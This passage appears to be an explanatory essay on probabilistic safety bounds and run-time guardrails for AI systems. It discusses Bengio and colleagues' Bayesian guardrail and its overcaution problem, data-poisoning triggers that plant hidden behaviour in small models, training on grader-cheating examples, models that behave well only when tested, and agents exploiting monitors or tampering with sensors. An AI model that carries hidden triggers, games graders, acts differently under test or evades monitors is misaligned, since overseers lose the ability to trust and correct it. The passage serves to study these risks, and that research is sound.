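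The formula multiplies conditional probabilities, as the chain rule did for machines that run through many windows. It therefore assumes that if the model has been right at every step so far, the probability that it is wrong at the next step is at most ε. A bound on the average error rate is not enough. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one model error, equally likely to occur at any step. The error rate at each step is 0.001, so the formula would give 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37 as the probability of a run without errors. The true probability is 0, because a run that reaches its last step without an error is certain to have one there.

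Even the conditional assumption supports only a guarantee from the start state. Suppose the controller's model is perfect everywhere except in D, where it is always wrong. One run in 1,000 enters D, and the model is wrong at the next step. The assumption still holds with ε = 0.001. A guarantee from every reachable state requires the error to be at most ε after every history, including the rare histories that enter D.

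If the specification allows a risk of p, model error adds to it, and the real risk may be as high as p + 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With p = 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 100, the total is about 0.002, so an error of one in 100,000 per step roughly doubles the bound.

### Trusting the most alarming plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose to bound the risk of each action in its context while the system runs. Bengio explains why for general readers in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Safety tests are "spot checks", and an AI system that passes them may still be dangerous in conditions the testers did not think of. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well during the test. The alternative is to assess the risk case by case and reject whatever seems too dangerous.

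The guardrail uses a set of *theories*, each a complete hypothesis about how the observations arise. Each theory gives a probability of harm for every context, such as a state together with a proposed action. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' theorem turns into a posterior probability as data come in. The guardrail rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit C.

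Averaging the theories' estimates could be dangerous, because the true theory may be in the minority. Taking the highest estimate would be safe but would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the estimate of a theory that gives a high probability of harm and is still plausible. They prove two main results, both assuming that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero.

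The simpler result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once there are enough data, this theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true harm probability. By then the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only if its harm probability is higher. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

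The stronger result drops the independence assumption, so the agent's own actions may influence the data. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk estimate among the kept theories is never below the true risk in any context.

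The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also gave the p/q limit for the controller. One divided by the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, so with probability at least 1 − δ that posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The posterior then always exceeds α, and because all theories' posteriors sum to 1, the true theory is always kept.

In the notation for nested formulas, with each history treated as a state, the guarded system satisfies

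P≥1−δ[G(harm ∨ P≤C[F≤1 harm])],

provided that it can safely stop when the guardrail rejects every action. The outer probability is measured from the start. In a share δ of runs, the data may mislead the guardrail, and these could be the very runs in which something rare has gone wrong. With δ = 0.01, the theorem permits the guardrail to underestimate the risk every time a one-in-a-million event occurs.

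### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated game. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features earn a reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory. The reward also varies at random, and any single reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The actions that tend to earn the most reward are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion. If the guardrail rejects all ten actions, the game ends harmlessly.

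The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails and limits. A guardrail that knew the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when the limit C was small enough, but explosions were common with C = 0.1. Taking 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each would lead to an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

The behavior of the guardrail from the stronger theorem depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

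The theorem covers only a small part of that range. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so α must be below about 0.001 for any guarantee to apply, and below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. In a further test without rejections or explosions, the estimates at larger α were at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave estimates that were too low, so a guardrail whose estimates are high enough in most cases can still underestimate the risk of the more dangerous actions.

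### One action at a time

In the game, the guardrail applies the every-reachable-state bound to histories instead of states, with a horizon of one step. It assesses only the history that has occurred. As with hidden Markov models, this is much easier than certifying every possible history in advance.

One-step checks don't limit the total risk over many actions, because small risks accumulate. They also miss actions that lead to harm only later. Suppose an operator could deliberately switch the controller into its degraded mode. The switch causes no harm at the next step, so a one-step check would allow it, however strict its limit. Once the controller is in degraded mode, rejecting actions may no longer prevent harm.

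A designer can define "harm" to include later consequences, but the theories must then also predict what the agent will do next. Dalrymple's programme document describes an alternative in which a verifier must certify, before each action, that a simple backup controller would still very likely be able to bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over at once. The previous check has already certified that it can very likely recover from the current state.

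### One in a million on average

Suppose an AI model produces harmful output in 99% of its answers to prompts that contain a certain phrase, and never otherwise. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the average rate is

Pr(trigger) · Pr(harm | trigger) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

A second model has a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output on every prompt. Both models meet a limit of one in a million for a randomly chosen prompt. If the limit is instead 0.001 on every prompt, the second model is well within it, but the first exceeds it by a factor of 990.

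Random testing barely distinguishes the two models. In a test of 100,000 prompts, each has roughly a 10% chance of producing any harmful output. In a billion prompts from ordinary users, each produces about 1,000 harmful outputs. But someone who learns the phrase gets harmful output from the first model almost every time, and would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of getting it from the second. The first model's average risk depends on the phrase staying rare, just as the controller's starting risk depended on the probability of entering D.

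Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how easily a model can acquire such a trigger. They took 5,000 number lists that a copy of the small open model Qwen3-8B had written for a user called Michael while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the trained model answered in German to 72.0% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answered in German to 98.7% of the prompts that mentioned Michael. If one prompt in a million mentioned Michael, Qwen3-8B would answer in German to an average of 0.72 prompts per million.

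Answering in German is harmless, but Clarke and colleagues found a weaker effect with real misbehaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small tasks, under instructions that its only goal was to pass the grading script. When these examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, 15.7% of the model's answers under those instructions were misaligned, compared with 6.7% when they made up all of it. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's. Similar instructions that were not in the training data produced part of the effect, so a trigger need not be an exact phrase.

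Testers can learn more by studying each prompt separately. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is very small. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to the highest in a much larger one. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across the paper's tests of the most dangerous prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

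The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, and Jones and colleagues warn that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail. The method suits risks that rise gradually from one prompt to the next. It would probably miss a trigger like "Michael", because the prompts without the name gave no German answers to extrapolate from.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that computes a provable lower bound on the probability that a single suspicious prompt leads to harmful output. The algorithm first explores the continuations most likely to be harmful, so the lower bound can be useful even when that probability is extremely small. If the lower bound is above the per-prompt limit, the prompt provably violates that limit, but a lower bound below the limit does not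 prove that the prompt is safe.

### Certifying what has hardly ever happened

A bound after every history must also hold after the histories the designers know least about. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm after the trigger phrase is at most 0.001, they need about 3,000 harmless answers to prompts that contain it. They can write those prompts themselves if they know the phrase, but if they have to wait for it to turn up in ordinary use, they need about three billion prompts.

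The starting bound avoids this difficulty legitimately, because an event with probability 10⁻⁶ can add at most 10⁻⁶ to the total probability of harm, whatever follows it. But the certificate would look the same whether the designers had established that the system was safe after the event or knew nothing about its safety then. If they had to give a bound for every history, they would have to admit that they had no useful one for histories that include the event. The starting bound also needs good evidence that the event is rare, and an attacker can make the event common.

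Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a broader form of the objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately. They want the world model to include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. They add that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues can reject an action that a guardrail based on average risk would allow. Suppose one theory, with a prior of 0.99, implies that an action is always safe. Another, with a prior of 0.01, implies that it is safe except after a certain trigger, when it causes harm with probability 0.99. As long as the trigger never appears in the data, the theories predict the same observations, so more data doesn't change their posteriors. If the trigger then appears, the average estimate of the risk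 is about 0.01, and an averaging guardrail with a limit of 0.05 allows the action. The cautious guardrail with α = 0.0004 keeps the second theory, estimates the risk at 0.99 and rejects the action.

If 1,000 theories, each with a different trigger, share the same prior of 0.01 equally, each has a prior of 0.00001. To cover the true one with 95% confidence, α must then be below 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that setting, the guardrail rejects the action after all 1,000 triggers, although at most one of them is dangerous. With a larger α, it might allow the action after all of them, including the dangerous one. Only evidence about the triggers or a better prior can improve on this.

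Limiting such overcaution is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. They also need efficient ways to calculate the posteriors and to find the plausible theory under which harm is most likely while the system runs. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so they hope to derive bounds from partial explanations. They also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. A neural network would have to estimate these quantities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

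Data can also fail to distinguish a theory about whether harm has occurred from a theory about whether the sensors have recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensors. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm treats tampering as harmful.

### The bounds in later work

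ARIA's second programme document, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), again does not specify the starting point. It describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic or comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Dalrymple's version gave an example of such a comparison with a limit of 10⁻⁴. Ammann also plans run-time monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the world model, which could reveal that the model has become unreliable in the current situation even if its average error is small.

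Dalrymple had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks a timely consensus is less likely, and the programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and verification.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, bound the risk of particular actions by agents that must follow security rules, when the programs that check for violations sometimes fail. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of private data. If their errors are independent, both miss the same item 0.01% of the time, but if they fail on the same items, both miss it 1% of the time. The paper's upper bound on the probability of a violation holds however the checkers' errors are correlated, so it does not depend on an assumption that may fail in unusual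 cases.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the Bayesian guardrail, for an AI system that predicts the consequences of its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm, p, with and without it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set limit. A separate limit applies to the increase over the whole deployment, compared with never answering.

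The limit per answer resembles a bound at every visited history, but it covers only the risk that the answer adds. The guardrail can therefore still release some answers in a state that is already dangerous. For example, if the risk of harm is 0.89 without an answer and the limit is 0.1, it can release answers that raise the risk to less than about 0.90. The method assumes that staying silent is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

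The limit for the whole deployment resembles an initial-state bound, and keeping each answer within its own limit does not guarantee that the deployment stays within the overall one. If 100 answers each increased the log-odds by just under 0.1 and the increases added up, the risk could rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues state that designers must check or assume the overall limit separately. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing the overall limit among the answers or keeping a running risk budget, after establishing how the increases combine.

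Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded deployment would exceed the overall limit. The bound is small if such predictors are rare among untrained networks with a similar training loss, and if training does not make them much more common. Both the limit and the theorem use the probabilities that follow from the available data, which may differ from the true ones. The theorem therefore does not cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data, which are most likely in rare situations.
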